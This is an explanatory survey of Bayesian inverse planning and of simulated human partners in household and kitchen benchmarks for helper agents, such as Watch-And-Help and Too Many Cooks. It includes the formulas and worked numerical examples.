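# Bayesian inverse-planning agents as simulated collaborators in household and kitchen tasks

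## Inverse planning, and who infers whose goal in these tests

A simulated person is a program that takes a human's place when researchers train or test a helper agent. In household and kitchen tests, the simulated person has a task, such as laying a table for two, and the helper moves around the same rooms and tries to speed up the work. Simulated people usually plan by searching for actions that lead to a goal. Some also use inverse planning, which runs the search in reverse to infer a partner's goal from what would make the partner's behaviour sensible. Inverse planning began as a psychological theory of how people interpret one another's behaviour, and engineers now use it as one way to give a machine theory of mind, the ability to infer goals, beliefs and intentions from behaviour.

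Either partner can infer the other's goal. *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020) describes a household test with a simulated person, Alice, and a helper agent, Bob. Bob infers Alice's goal, though not by inverse planning. Alice doesn't infer anyone's goal. In the kitchens of *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), every agent infers what all the cooks are doing, and none of them represents a human.

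### Why researchers simulate the person

Researchers simulate the human partner mainly because training and testing require so many runs. Puig and colleagues give their helpers 1,011 training tasks, then score each helper on a set of 100 test tasks, running every task five times with different random seeds, for a total of 500 runs per helper per test set. When they tested three of the helpers with real people, they ran 90 trials with 12 recruits and had to build a web interface first.

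A program also keeps no memory of an apartment between attempts, whereas a person who has already set the table alone knows where the plates are, which spoils a comparison between working alone and working with help. The program's true goal is also recorded, so researchers can check a helper's guess against it.

The simulated human in these tests does not have to be a planner. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained simulated humans to imitate recorded human play in the cooking game Overcooked-AI. Puig and colleagues considered imitation but wrote a planner instead, because they thought imitators would not reliably finish complex tasks in a home where much is out of sight. With either method, a helper tuned to work with the simulated human may not work well with real people.

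### Planning forwards and backwards

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. In a kitchen, it includes where each cook stands, where the food is and whether anyone has chopped it. An action is something an agent can do in that state, such as stepping left or picking up a plate. A goal is a state, or a set of states, that the agent is trying to bring about. Together with a rule for how actions change the state and a numerical penalty for each action, these define a Markov decision problem, the standard mathematical framework for choosing actions in sequence. Forward planning means searching for the actions that reach a known goal with the lowest expected total penalty.

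Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, illustrate the framework with a head chef. The state covers staff, ingredients, burners and counter space, and the actions include delegating tasks as well as cooking. If the chef sends a line cook for two raw eggs, an observer can't tell from the order alone whether the chef intends to make a frittata or a soufflé. Inverse problems generally have this ambiguity. Several goals fit the same behaviour, so an observer needs prior expectations about which goals are likely and a way to grade how well each one fits.

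Bayes' rule combines the two:

$$P(g \mid a_{1:T}, s_{1:T}) \;\propto\; P(g)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q_g(s_t,a_t)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q_g(s_t,a')\big)}$$

Here $g$ is a candidate goal and $P(g)$ is its prior probability. The product runs over the observed actions $a_t$, each taken in state $s_t$. $Q_g(s,a)$ is the expected future reward minus expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then planning well for goal $g$. If each step has a cost of 1 and there are no other costs or rewards, $Q$ is minus the number of steps needed to reach the goal, starting with that action. To get these values, the observer has to solve a forward planning problem for every candidate goal, which is why the method is called inverse planning and why it slows down when there are many goals.

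The remaining symbol, $\beta$, is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably the observer assumes an agent picks its best action. At zero, the observer expects random choices, so the agent's actions carry no information about its goal. When $\beta$ is large, the observer expects the best action nearly every time.

Take a cook in a corridor, with a tomato three squares to the left and a lettuce three squares to the right. Each step costs 1. If the cook wants the tomato, stepping left has a $Q$ of −3 and stepping right has a $Q$ of −5 (one step away, then four back). If the cook wants the lettuce, the two values swap. The observer starts with equal priors and sees one step left. With $\beta = 1.3$, a cook who wants the tomato steps left with probability

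$$\frac{e^{-3.9}}{e^{-3.9}+e^{-6.5}} \approx 0.93,$$

and a cook who wants the lettuce does so with probability 0.07. The priors are equal, so the probability of tomato after one step is 0.93 / (0.93 + 0.07), or 0.93 again. With $\beta = 0.5$ the same step yields only 0.73, because an observer who expects more blunders reads less into each move. A second step left raises the two figures to about 0.99 and 0.88. A step back to the right instead returns both to exactly one half: under a fixed goal one of the two steps must have been a mistake, and the observer cannot tell which.

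The denominator matters more than it looks. Add a third goal, loitering, under which both steps have a $Q$ of 0, so that the cook goes left half the time. At $\beta = 1.3$ and with equal priors over the three goals, one step left now puts tomato at 0.62 and loitering at 0.33. Compare the raw values of $\exp(\beta Q)$ without normalising and loitering jumps to 0.98, merely because it is cheap. (Wang and colleagues print the likelihood with a proportionality sign in their main text; the full fraction is in their pseudocode.)

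Wang and colleagues fitted the 1.3 in the example to the judgements of people who watched their kitchen agents. It describes what observers assume and does not directly measure how carefully the agents act. Values of $\beta$ from different papers are only loosely comparable, since $\beta$ multiplies $Q$ and each paper sets its own scale of costs and rewards.

### Where the idea came from

The formula was originally a claim about human spectators. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) used it in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* to infer the goals of figures in a simple animated world, and tested it in detail in their 2009 paper. Sixteen participants watched small circles, described to them as aliens, move through mazes towards objects marked A, B and C. The animation paused partway and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

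In some of the mazes, a wall had a gap in it. An alien heading for B should go through the gap, so an alien that walks around the wall is probably heading somewhere else, even if its last few steps fit A and B equally well. Participants reasoned this way, rating A nearly twice as likely as B in such cases.

Baker and colleagues compared three versions of inverse planning with a crude rule of thumb that takes the goal to be whatever the alien has just moved towards. A version in which the alien keeps one goal throughout correlated with people's ratings at 0.82. A version that allowed an intermediate stop reached 0.93, and one that allowed the alien to change its mind reached 0.97. The rule of thumb scored 0.96, so the best version of inverse planning barely beat a rule that involves no planning. The clips with the gap are better evidence for inverse planning, because the rule of thumb rated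 A and B about equal and people did not. In a second experiment, participants saw a longer stretch of the path and judged what the alien had in mind at an earlier point. The version with changing goals reached 0.95, the rule of thumb 0.91 and the single fixed goal only 0.57.

That second experiment also shows that $\beta$ reflects participants' assumptions about the aliens rather than the aliens' actual behavior. It reused the paths of the first, yet the best-fitting $\beta$ for the changing-goal version fell from 2.0 to 0.5. Baker and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have caused the drop, because they told participants that scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go. The harder task may also have contributed.

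Also in 2009, Ullman, Baker and colleagues turned from goals about objects to goals about other agents in *Help or Hinder*. Their clips showed a small agent and a large one in a maze with a flower and a tree. The small agent wanted to reach one of these objects. The large agent might also want to reach an object, or it might want to help or hinder the small one. For a large agent that helps or hinders, they defined its reward as the small agent's expected reward multiplied by $\rho$, minus the cost of the large agent's own moves. The number $\rho$ is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. Under this definition, pushing, clearing a path or standing aside can each count as help if it raises the small agent's expected reward.

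Twenty adults judged 96 clips. Inverse planning correlated with their judgements at 0.83, against 0.77 for a statistical model built from visual cues such as distances and recent movement. The cue model was slightly better at object goals but much worse at telling help from hindrance (0.44 against 0.73), and it transferred badly between mazes with and without a movable boulder. Inverse planning failed to classify a push as help, as people did, when the large agent nudged the small one a single step towards a flower it had nearly reached. The small agent hardly needed the push, and pushing carried a penalty in the model.

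The large agent in this model is given the small agent's goal before it plans. Only the viewer of the clip, whether a human or a program, has to infer anything.

Both studies assumed that agents could see the whole maze. In 2017 Baker, Julian Jara-Ettinger, Saxe and Tenenbaum dropped that assumption, so that the observer infers a goal and a belief together. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, credit the approach to them and write it as

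$$P(g, b^t \mid s^{1:t}, a^{1:t-1}) \propto P(g)\,P(b^0)\prod_{\tau=1}^{t} \pi(a^\tau \mid g, b^\tau)\,P(b^\tau \mid b^{\tau-1}, s^\tau).$$

The new quantity $b$ is the agent's belief about the world, such as which cupboard holds the glasses. The term $\pi$ is the probability of an action given both goal and belief, and has the same role as the earlier fraction with $\beta$. The last term describes how the belief changes as the agent looks around.

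*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) includes a task that shows why the belief is needed. The task adapts a food-truck experiment by Baker and colleagues. A diner who can see only an open Chinese restaurant walks on until the Japanese one is in view, finds it closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. An observer who takes the diner's beliefs into account concludes that the diner likes Japanese food best and had hoped to find the place open, while an observer who ignores them just sees someone wander off and return. If the Japanese restaurant had been open, the same walk would reveal no clear preference.

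Gelpí and colleagues also say the method's main practical weakness is that someone usually has to write out the possible goals and actions by hand, so they have a language model propose them. Zhang and colleagues instead use language models to estimate how probable each action is under goals and beliefs already given. In their tests, the program still only watches a person search an apartment and answers questions about that person's goals and beliefs.

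### The apartments and the kitchens

Watch-And-Help has the observer also take part in the task. It runs in VirtualHome-Social, a simulator with seven furnished apartments, two of which are used only for the helping stage of testing. A task's goal is a list of predicates, each a condition that must hold at the end, with a count. For example, "ON(plate, dinnertable): 2; ON(wineglass, dinnertable): 1" means that two plates and a wine glass must be on the dinner table, and any plates count. Goals have between two and eight predicates and come from five activities: setting the table, putting groceries away, preparing a simple meal, washing dishes, and reading with a snack. An agent sees only objects that are in its current room and not inside closed containers.

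Each task has two stages. In the Watch stage, Bob sees Alice carry out the task once. In the Help stage both agents start in a different apartment, where Alice pursues the same goal and Bob joins in, with a limit of 250 steps. The measure that recurs in this research is speedup:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{\text{steps alone}}{\text{steps together}} - 1$$

If Alice needs 120 steps alone and 80 with Bob, the speedup is 0.5. A helper that halves the time scores 1, one that saves no time scores 0, and one that doubles the time scores −0.5. Puig and colleagues also report the success rate, since some attempts never finish.

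Wang and colleagues' kitchens are much barer. Each is a small grid of floor squares and counters with a knife station and a delivery square. Cooks carry one object at a time and cannot walk through each other. The three recipes, which range from a plated chopped tomato to a salad, each break down into sub-tasks such as chopping the tomato or putting it on a plate. The three floor plans differ only in their counters. One leaves the room open, another leaves a narrow passage, and the last cuts the room in two, so the cooks must pass objects across the counters. A run ends when the cooks deliver the dish or after 100 time steps.

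Every cook sees the whole kitchen and knows the recipe, so no one's goal is in doubt. Cooks don't know the task allocation, meaning which agent is on which sub-task, and agents may share a sub-task. Two cooks and two available sub-tasks make four possible allocations. The same inverse planning applies, with an allocation in place of the goal $g$ and a product over the cooks as well as over time. In the divided kitchen, a lone cook cannot finish the salad, so there is no solo time from which to calculate speedup. Wang and colleagues count time steps and completed sub-tasks instead.

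Carroll's game, Overcooked-AI, is a separate environment from Wang and colleagues', and a result from one is not evidence about the other. The commercial video game *Overcooked* inspired both, and papers refer to both as "Overcooked". Agents in the line of work that includes Overcooked-AI learn beforehand from self-play (practice with copies of themselves) and from human data, while Wang and colleagues' agents plan afresh in each kitchen without such training.

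### Who infers what

Puig and several of the same colleagues later removed the Watch stage. In *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023), the helper gets no demonstration and has to infer the goal while the simulated person is already working.

| Test | Agent | What it infers about others | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch-And-Help (2020) | Simulated person | No one's goal | Forward planning from its own goal |
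| Watch-And-Help (2020) | Helper agent | The person's goal, from one demonstration | Trained classifier |
| Online Watch-And-Help (2023) | Simulated person | No one's goal | The same planner as in 2020 |
| Online Watch-And-Help (2023) | Helper agent (NOPA) | The person's goal, updated during the task | Neural network proposes goals, inverse planning rejects some |
| Grid kitchens (2020) | Every Bayesian Delegation agent | The current task allocation | Inverse planning with $\exp(\beta Q)$ |

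The simulated person in the 2020 household test tracks only its own beliefs about where objects are. When it notices that the helper has moved something, it plans again without inferring why. In the 2023 version, both agents can see the whole apartment, so neither has to guess where things are.

The 2020 helper infers a goal without inverse planning. Its classifier is a neural network that reads the demonstration state by state and estimates how many times each of 30 predicates appears in the goal, but it never computes what a planner with that goal would have done. The 2023 helper does compute this, though more crudely than the formula above. It predicts a plan for each proposed goal and discards the goal once the person does something that is not in the plan, whereas $\exp(\beta Q)$ would have lowered the goal's probability gradually.

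None of these rows has an inverse planner as the simulated human. Such a simulated human might watch the helper carry a wine glass to the dishwasher, conclude that the helper had misread the goal, and deal with the plates first. Some of Wang and colleagues' experiments come close. In their ad hoc pairings, a Bayesian Delegation agent (one that infers the task allocation and acts on the most likely one) shares a kitchen with an agent of another type that it hasn't worked with before. The other agent therefore has an inverse planner as its partner, but no helper trains against that planner. Wang and colleagues study Bayesian Delegation as a teammate and don't claim that it resembles a person.

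*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) puts an inverse planner in a human's place as the audience for an animation. It adapts Ullman and colleagues' model, recasting the two agents as a robot and a cube of cheese, and uses a program to search for movements that raise the simulated viewer's probability that the robot is helping. When the robot simply planned to be helpful, the viewer was left undecided, because the cheese was already at its goal and the robot went to a tile of its own. In the optimised version, the robot pushes the cheese to its goal tile and steps back. In one of the studies, human viewers were nine times more likely to identify the relationship between two characters from the optimised animations than from ordinary planning. The simulated viewer infers goals but never acts, so it has no task for a helper to speed up.

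## The view that a simulated person need only pursue its own goal

Alice, the simulated person in Watch-And-Help, pursues her own goal and leaves her helper to infer what it is. Puig and colleagues wanted to test whether a helper could infer a person's goal and fit in with her plan, so they needed a partner who could reliably finish the tasks. They don't defend this design as a theory of human cooperation.

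### Why a planner and not an imitator

Puig and colleagues chose a planner because they doubted that a program trained to imitate people would reliably complete complex tasks in these apartments. An agent there has, on average, 167 actions to choose from at each step, walks at most a metre per step, and may have to search several rooms and cupboards before it finds the first fork. The test goals also combine predicates in ways that the training tasks never do. A planner can work from the goal and the rules of the apartment alone, without the recordings an imitator would need to cover all these situations.

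The paper reports no trial of an imitator in the apartments, so this is a judgement, though a plausible one. The closest evidence comes from a helper that learned its basic actions by trial and error over 126,000 practice episodes. When it failed, it had usually picked up the right object but couldn't put it in the right place. Alice succeeds 95.4% of the time when working alone on tasks that mix two household activities.

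### One step of Alice

At the start of each step, Alice receives a list of the objects she can see and their positions relative to one another (the apple is in the bowl, the bowl is on the counter). She knows which objects exist in the apartment but not where the unseen ones are. For each object, she keeps a belief, which is a probability for every place it could be. Before she has seen anything, all places are equally likely.

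In the slides for their 2021 conference talk, Puig and colleagues illustrate this with a wine glass that could be in the drawer, the fridge or the cabinet, or on the counter. Alice looks in the cabinet and finds an apple but no glass. If each place started with a probability of 1/4, the cabinet's probability falls to zero and the other three rise to 1/3 each.

Alice draws one apartment at random from those that fit her beliefs and plans as if it were real. She keeps this imagined apartment from step to step and redraws an object's location only when she sees something that rules it out, such as an empty fridge where she expected the juice. If she redrew locations at every step, she might set off for the drawer at one step and turn round for the counter at the next.

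Planning then happens at two levels. The upper level chooses sub-goals, each of which is one goal predicate tied to particular objects. The candidates are the predicates that Alice has still to satisfy and can satisfy in the apartment she imagines. Puig and colleagues give the example of a goal that calls for two plates on the dinner table. In Alice's imagined apartment, the plates are objects 12 and 52, the table is object 31, and neither plate is on it yet, so her possible sub-goals are ON(12, 31) and ON(52, 31).

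She orders the sub-goals using Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible sequences for a limited number of steps and spends more effort on those that have gone well so far. Two plates allow only two orders, but eight predicates spread over several rooms allow far more, and the search samples them instead of checking each one.

Suppose it puts plate 12 first. The lower level finds the actions by regression planning, which works backward from the desired result. For plate 12 to be on the table, Alice must put it there, so she must be at the table with the plate in her hand. Before that she must walk to the table, and before that she must grab the plate, which requires walking to it. She can do that now, so the search stops.

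Alice takes that first action while the helper takes its own, and at the next step she updates her beliefs and plans again. If the plate is four metres away, she goes through this cycle at least four times before she can pick it up. She learns what the helper has done only from what she sees. Suppose Bob puts plate 52 on the table while she is fetching plate 12. Once she sees the table, she needs one more plate instead of two, and she removes ON(52, 31) from her list.

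Alice's planning takes 0.05 seconds per step on average. That comes to about 12.5 seconds for a run that lasts the full 250 steps and less than two hours for 500 such runs, which makes her practical as a stand-in for people.

The search alone would give Alice no reason to close a cupboard, because closing it takes a step and satisfies no predicate. Puig and colleagues added a rule to the upper level that makes her close a container when she finds nothing she needs in it, or once she has taken out or put in everything she meant to. They judged that this made her behave more like people do at home. The rule also affects the helper, who can't see into closed containers either.

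### How good a planner she is

Puig and colleagues describe Alice as having bounded rationality, meaning her plans are reasonably efficient but not the best possible. They can make her plans better or worse by changing how many sequences the tree search simulates, how many steps each one runs, and how readily the search tries options it has explored less.

Alice makes mistakes because she cuts her search for a plan short and plans for an apartment that may not match the real one. None of her settings is the rationality parameter β. An agent governed by β also chooses worse actions at times, but the worse an action is, the less likely the agent is to choose it. If Alice imagines the wine glass in the fridge, extra simulations will only get her to the fridge more efficiently. Her uniform starting beliefs make this kind of error more common than it needs to be, because they give the fridge the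 same chance of holding a wine glass as the cabinet, and people who watched recordings of her remarked on the odd order in which she sometimes searched. Puig and colleagues also ran a version of Alice with full knowledge of the apartment to find the upper limit of performance.

### What she does not represent

Alice can often manage without any beliefs about what Bob, the helper, is trying to do. In one of Puig and colleagues' recorded examples, Bob opens a cabinet that contains the bottle of wine Alice is looking for, and she walks over and takes it. In another, Bob removes an apple from a cabinet without Alice seeing, and she later goes back for it. She takes some unnecessary steps, but corrects her belief when she sees the empty cabinet.

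Pursuing only her own goal can trap Alice in a loop when Bob has the wrong goal. In a run that Puig and colleagues describe, Alice wanted a wine glass on the dinner table, but Bob had concluded that she wanted it in the dishwasher. Each time he took the glass away, the predicate ON(wineglass, dinnertable) became unsatisfied again, so she went to get it back. She couldn't predict from her beliefs that he would take it again, so the loop continued. A human player in the same situation dealt with the other objects first. When the helper pursued randomly chosen goals, conflicts of this kind appeared in 40% of runs.

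The planner could account for a partner, although Alice's version has no step for doing so. One of the helpers uses essentially the same planner as Alice, with separate observations and beliefs. When the researchers give it Alice's true goal, it predicts which sub-goal she will pursue next and removes that one from its own options, so that the two don't both go for the same fork.

There is an argument for letting Alice, the simulated person, pursue only her own goal. Puig and colleagues treat the struggle over the wine glass as a fault in the helper, Bob. When Alice reverses something Bob has done, that is evidence that Bob has misread her goal, and a better helper would revise its guess. If she worked around the mistake instead, a confused helper would score better than it should. The drawback is that the test may exaggerate how much harm a confused helper does among people who would work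 around it. Puig and colleagues acted on this diagnosis in 2023 by changing the helper and keeping the person's planner.

### A person who asks and answers

Alice never speaks, but *GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024) tests assistants that decide for themselves when to say something, which requires a simulated person who can converse. For its household tests, *GOMA* extends the Watch-And-Help planner so that the person asks for help with a randomly chosen subset of its goal predicates and answers the assistant's questions.

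The request reveals only part of the goal, so the assistant still has to infer the rest. It must also infer what the person believes about where things are. After each step it updates the probability of every candidate goal $g$:

$$b_{\text{new}}(g) \;\propto\; P(a \mid g)\,P(u \mid g)\,b_{\text{old}}(g)$$

Here $a$ is the person's latest action and $u$ is the latest message. This is the usual Bayesian update with an extra factor for speech. Ying and colleagues use a language model to carry it out. The assistant tracks the person's beliefs by keeping a set of guesses about what the person has seen and been told.

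With those estimates it can work out whether a fact is worth mentioning. The value of sharing a fact $s$ is

$$R(\text{share } s) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{with } s} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{without } s}\big) - C,$$

where the two $\pi$ terms are the person's expected plans with and without that knowledge, KL measures how far the first departs from the second, and $C$ is the cost of speaking. Staying silent is worth zero. In one example the assistant sees the person open the fridge while the plates are on the coffee table. Telling the person so changes the plan a great deal, and the person goes to the coffee table. If the assistant mentioned an object that the person didn't need, the plan would stay the same, the KL term would be zero, and the remark would be worth $-C$.

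Over 25 household scenarios, the pair finished in about 20 steps on average, a speedup of 0.56. However, the simulated person kept listening to an assistant that announced the locations of random objects, whereas real participants stopped paying attention to it. In simulation, that assistant did slightly better than one that said nothing, because it occasionally mentioned something useful.

Ying and colleagues' formal model of the human includes beliefs about what the assistant believes and wants, but they describe no such beliefs in the program that simulates the human in their household tests. Their kitchen tests extend the simulator that Wu, Wang and colleagues describe in the 2021 journal version of *Too many cooks*. Ying and colleagues say that the planner from that paper controls the simulated person, but they don't say whether they also used the paper's inference of task allocations.

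These kitchens have two rooms, with one cook in each, and neither cook can see into the other room. Cooked food gradually cools, so one cook shouldn't finish the burger long before the other has started on the fries. The assistant has to estimate how far the person has got, and it can ask or report its own progress. The speedup in these kitchens was 0.45.

### People with physical limits

Alice can reach every shelf and lift anything her task requires. Du, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation*, a test known as CHAIC, object that such simulations leave out the people who most need assistance. They built four simulated people with physical constraints:

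- a child 1.2 metres tall, who can reach no higher than 1.5 metres
- a wheelchair user, who can reach between 0.25 and 1.5 metres and may find the way blocked by furniture
- a shopper pushing a bicycle, who moves slowly, has to park it before picking anything up, and has a small child who may run off
- a frail person with a sixth of the normal strength, who is moving house

Trying to do something beyond these limits doesn't always fail. If the attempt exceeds a limit by $\delta$, its chance of success is

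$$p = \frac{e^{-\delta/c}}{k},$$

with $c$ and $k$ constant. Each further $c$ of excess cuts the chance to about 37% of what it was. An object that is both too high and too heavy has the two probabilities multiplied together.

The simulated person follows handwritten rules, without tree search or an imagined apartment. They explore until they find something useful. If more than half the time is left and they have no container in hand, they fetch a container first; otherwise, they fetch the nearest target object. They make a delivery when they can carry no more, or when they are carrying something and less than a quarter of the time is left. The program also receives the correct identity of every object in view, so the person never mistakes an orange for an apple.

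The helper gets only colour and depth images from its own viewpoint. From these it has to infer which objects the person is collecting and what the person can't do, and a failed attempt to pick something up is a clue to both. Du and colleagues trained a video classifier to tell failed pick-ups from successful ones, and it labelled 86% of validation clips correctly. Even so, the person wanted between 25% and 74% of the objects that their GPT-4 helper delivered, depending on the task, compared with 82% to 91% for a helper that knew the goal. The wheelchair user, working alone among obstacles, delivered just 7% of the targets. Moving the obstacles would have been an obvious way to help, but the language-model helpers often carried objects themselves instead.

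Du and colleagues concede that fixed rules make these people's behaviour lack diversity, and suggest that language models could control them instead.

### People who may not want the help

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Help*, also vary what the person can do, but for a different reason. They want a helper that steps in only where the person is stuck, because taking over a task the person can manage alone may damage their confidence.

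Each simulated person has six numbers between 0 and 1, which set how high they can reach, how much they can lift, and whether they can open things, close them, switch them on and switch them off. There are seven types of person, one fully able and six with a single limitation. The most severe weight limit is 0.1, which is too low to lift a potato, since a potato weighs 0.18 in the simulator.

An expert planner with complete information controls the simulated person. It divides a task such as making coffee into goals (get the mug, put it in the machine, turn the machine on, turn it off) and works through them, taking the shortest path to each object or jumping straight to it. Unlike Alice, this person never searches through cupboards at length. The helper has to use the person's recent behaviour to infer their current goal and the six numbers.

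Cao and colleagues give the helper 20 points for completing one of the person's goals and take away 30 if the person could have done it alone. Unnecessary help therefore loses the helper 10 points, before the small deduction for each step. They say the 30-point penalty represents the person's emotions, but the training program calculates it from the six numbers, and the simulated person shows no emotion and doesn't object or push the helper aside.

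A helper that faced this penalty from the start of training completed only 18% of the test tasks. When Cao and colleagues trained a helper to help first and introduced the penalty later, it completed 48%, about the same as one trained equally long without the penalty. It also scored higher than that helper on a measure of how much of its help was necessary, 0.50 compared with 0.46.

### Language models in the person's place

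The suggestion in CHAIC has since become common practice. *COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, including Puig, 2025) uses a language model to simulate people with personalities and routines. At the start of each hour from 9 am to 9 pm, each simulated person forms an intention that suits their traits, the time of day, their surroundings and what they have already done, then breaks it into tasks.

The easier of COOPERA's two settings is an open-ended version of Watch-And-Help, in which each intention becomes three pick-and-place tasks. The robot sees a video of the first task, with a written description, and has to infer the intention and help with the rest. The harder setting has five tasks, which might include brushing teeth at the mirror, and the robot gets no description. Both partners know where everything is, so Ma and colleagues include more variety in what people want but leave out Alice's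 uncertainty about objects.

When the day ends, the person gives the robot feedback, and so evaluates the helper more than Alice does. But the person still doesn't choose the next activity by guessing the robot's goal.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, reuse these simulated people and have them answer clarifying questions. Before acting, the robot decides whether to ask about the person's intention, about the specific task, or not at all. He and colleagues score it by

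$$U = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \text{questions per step}}.$$

A robot that gives the right help half the time without asking scores 0.5. One that asks a question every second step has to be right more than 75% of the time to score higher. As in Smart Help, the scoring penalizes the robot for bothering someone, and the simulated person doesn't get annoyed.

Some simulated people can refuse a robot's request. In *Transforming Monolithic Foundation Models into Embodied Multi-Agent Architectures for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a robot can ask to borrow an object from a person, and a language model may reply that the person is busy or give no reply. The robot then has to find another way to do its task. The refusal depends on whether the scenario lists the person as available, which may change partway through.

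The original kind of planner still plays the person in Online Watch-And-Help, which *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses to test a helper built on a small language model. In training, the helper earns a reward for proposing goals that would make the person's observed actions likely. It then updates several possible goals at every step of the task. Its best version achieved a speedup of 0.19, while a helper with random goals slowed the person down slightly. Only the helper infers its partner's goals, and *MindZero* lists recursive reasoning, in which agents reason about one another's reasoning, as something its framework does not yet model.

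## The view that a simulated person must infer what its partner is doing

Two people making a salad together seldom need to discuss who will chop the tomato. One of them reaches for it, so the other takes the lettuce. Wang and colleagues want agents that can coordinate with people as quickly and flexibly as people do with one another. They argue that what a cook should do next depends on what the other cooks intend, which nobody can see directly. People infer these intentions from one another's actions, so the agents need this ability too, known as theory of mind.

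The argument is about cooperative agents in general. Wang and colleagues don't apply it to simulated people, but it obviously applies to them too. If real people watch a helper, guess what it is doing and adjust, then Alice, who does none of this, is an incomplete model of them.

The case for inference is strongest when partners have never worked together and can't talk. A family that has cooked together for years can rely on habit, and someone with a talking helper can ask it what it is doing. Wang and colleagues partly accept this, since they expect larger groups to need hierarchies, norms and conventions as well as inference. The way people coordinate also doesn't prove that agents can't coordinate by other means. In Wang and colleagues' algorithm, Bayesian Delegation, an agent must infer at every step what its partners are doing.

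### From a recipe to a list of allocations

The algorithm starts with a recipe, written in a planning language called STRIPS as a starting state, a goal and a set of possible steps. Each step has conditions that must hold before a cook can begin it and results that hold once it is complete. Every step has the form Merge(X, Y), which means bringing X and Y to the same place. Chopping a tomato is a merge of tomato and knife, and serving the salad is a merge of the full plate and the delivery square. A search through all possible sequences finds the shortest ones that turn the raw ingredients into a delivered dish, and the steps in those sequences become the sub-tasks.

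Wang and colleagues needed this structure because the kitchen gives no reward for partial progress. Standard reinforcement learning on whole recipes never succeeded with the computing power they had.

The recipe fixes only part of the order of steps. A cook must chop the tomato before plating it but can chop the lettuce before or after that. Once both are chopped, there are three ways to finish the salad: combine them and then plate the mixture, plate the tomato and add the lettuce, or plate the lettuce and add the tomato. Cooks who have different orders in mind can work against each other, especially in the divided kitchen, where neither can finish alone. The recipe also doesn't specify which cook should combine two objects or, if both objects can move, where they should meet.

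At each time step, an agent finds the sub-tasks that can start now and lists every task allocation, meaning every way of giving each cook one of them. With $k$ sub-tasks and $n$ cooks there are $k^n$ such allocations, so three cooks with three sub-tasks have 27.

Before the agent has seen anyone move, it gives each allocation $ta$ a prior probability:

$$P(ta) \propto \sum_{\mathcal{T} \in ta} \frac{1}{V_{\mathcal{T}}(s)}$$

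Here $V_{\mathcal{T}}(s)$ is the estimated cost of completing sub-task $\mathcal{T}$ from the current state $s$. Quick sub-tasks have a low cost and so a large $1/V$, so allocations made up of them start with a higher probability. Any allocation that includes a sub-task nobody can start yet gets a probability of zero.

After every time step, the agent updates these probabilities by inverse planning, multiplying in the likelihood of every cook's action, including its own. It then picks the most likely allocation and takes one action towards completing its own sub-task in that allocation.

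When the set of possible allocations changes, because someone has finished a sub-task or made a new one possible, the agent discards its beliefs and calculates a new prior. Some update is necessary, since "cook 1 is chopping the tomato" is no longer possible once the tomato has been chopped. But the reset also erases anything the agent might have learned about its partner's habits, such as always heading for the nearest job. The physical state of the kitchen does carry over. If someone is already carrying the lettuce and has nearly reached the knife, chopping it will take few further steps, and the new prior reflects that.

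### The tomato and the lettuce, with numbers

Suppose two cooks are making a salad and have not chopped anything yet. In this invented example, the tomato is two squares from the knife and the lettuce is four. In the first conference version of their paper, Wang and colleagues set the prior from the inverse of the distance between the two objects to be merged, which gives 1/2 for chopping the tomato and 1/4 for chopping the lettuce.

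Their formula doesn't specify whether a sub-task that both cooks share counts once or twice. If it counts once, each of the two ways to split the work scores 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, sharing the tomato scores 1/2, and sharing the lettuce scores 1/4. These four scores add up to 9/4, and dividing each by that total gives the priors in the table.

The cooks now make their first move. Both are standing between the two foods, with the tomato to the left and the lettuce to the right. To keep the arithmetic short, each can only step left, step right or stand still, and they don't block each other. Wang and colleagues charge 1 for every time step and another 0.1 for moving. For a cook who wants the tomato, standing still therefore wastes 1, and a step to the right wastes 2.2 (1.1 to go and 1.1 to come back). The distance still to cover is the same in each case and cancels out. With $\beta = 1.3$ as before,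 the cook steps left with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.3 \times 1} + e^{-1.3 \times 2.2}} \approx 0.75,$$

stands still with probability 0.20 and steps right with probability 0.04. The figures for a cook who wants the lettuce are the mirror image, and the example treats a cook on a shared sub-task as if that cook were doing it alone.

If cook 1 steps left and cook 2 steps right, the allocation that gives cook 1 the tomato and cook 2 the lettuce scores 1/3 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.188. Sharing the tomato scores 2/9 × 0.75 × 0.04, or about 0.007, because cook 2's step would then be a mistake. Scoring the other two allocations the same way and dividing each score by the total gives the fourth column of the table. The last column gives the results if both cooks step left.

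| Allocation | Sum of 1/V | Prior | After one cook steps each way | After both step towards the tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook 1 tomato, cook 2 lettuce | 3/4 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Cook 1 lettuce, cook 2 tomato | 3/4 | 0.33 | under 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Both tomato | 1/2 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Both lettuce | 1/4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |

Both outcomes could easily occur, because the prior makes the two ways of splitting the work equally likely. If the tie breaks the same way for both cooks, they set off in different directions, and after one step they are nearly certain who is doing what. If it breaks differently, each decides that the tomato is its own job and the lettuce is the other's, so both go left. Each then concludes, with a probability of 0.85, that they are chopping the tomato together. Neither had planned this, but they now agree about what they are doing. They lose some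 time because the lettuce is left until the tomato is done, but they don't compete for the tomato.

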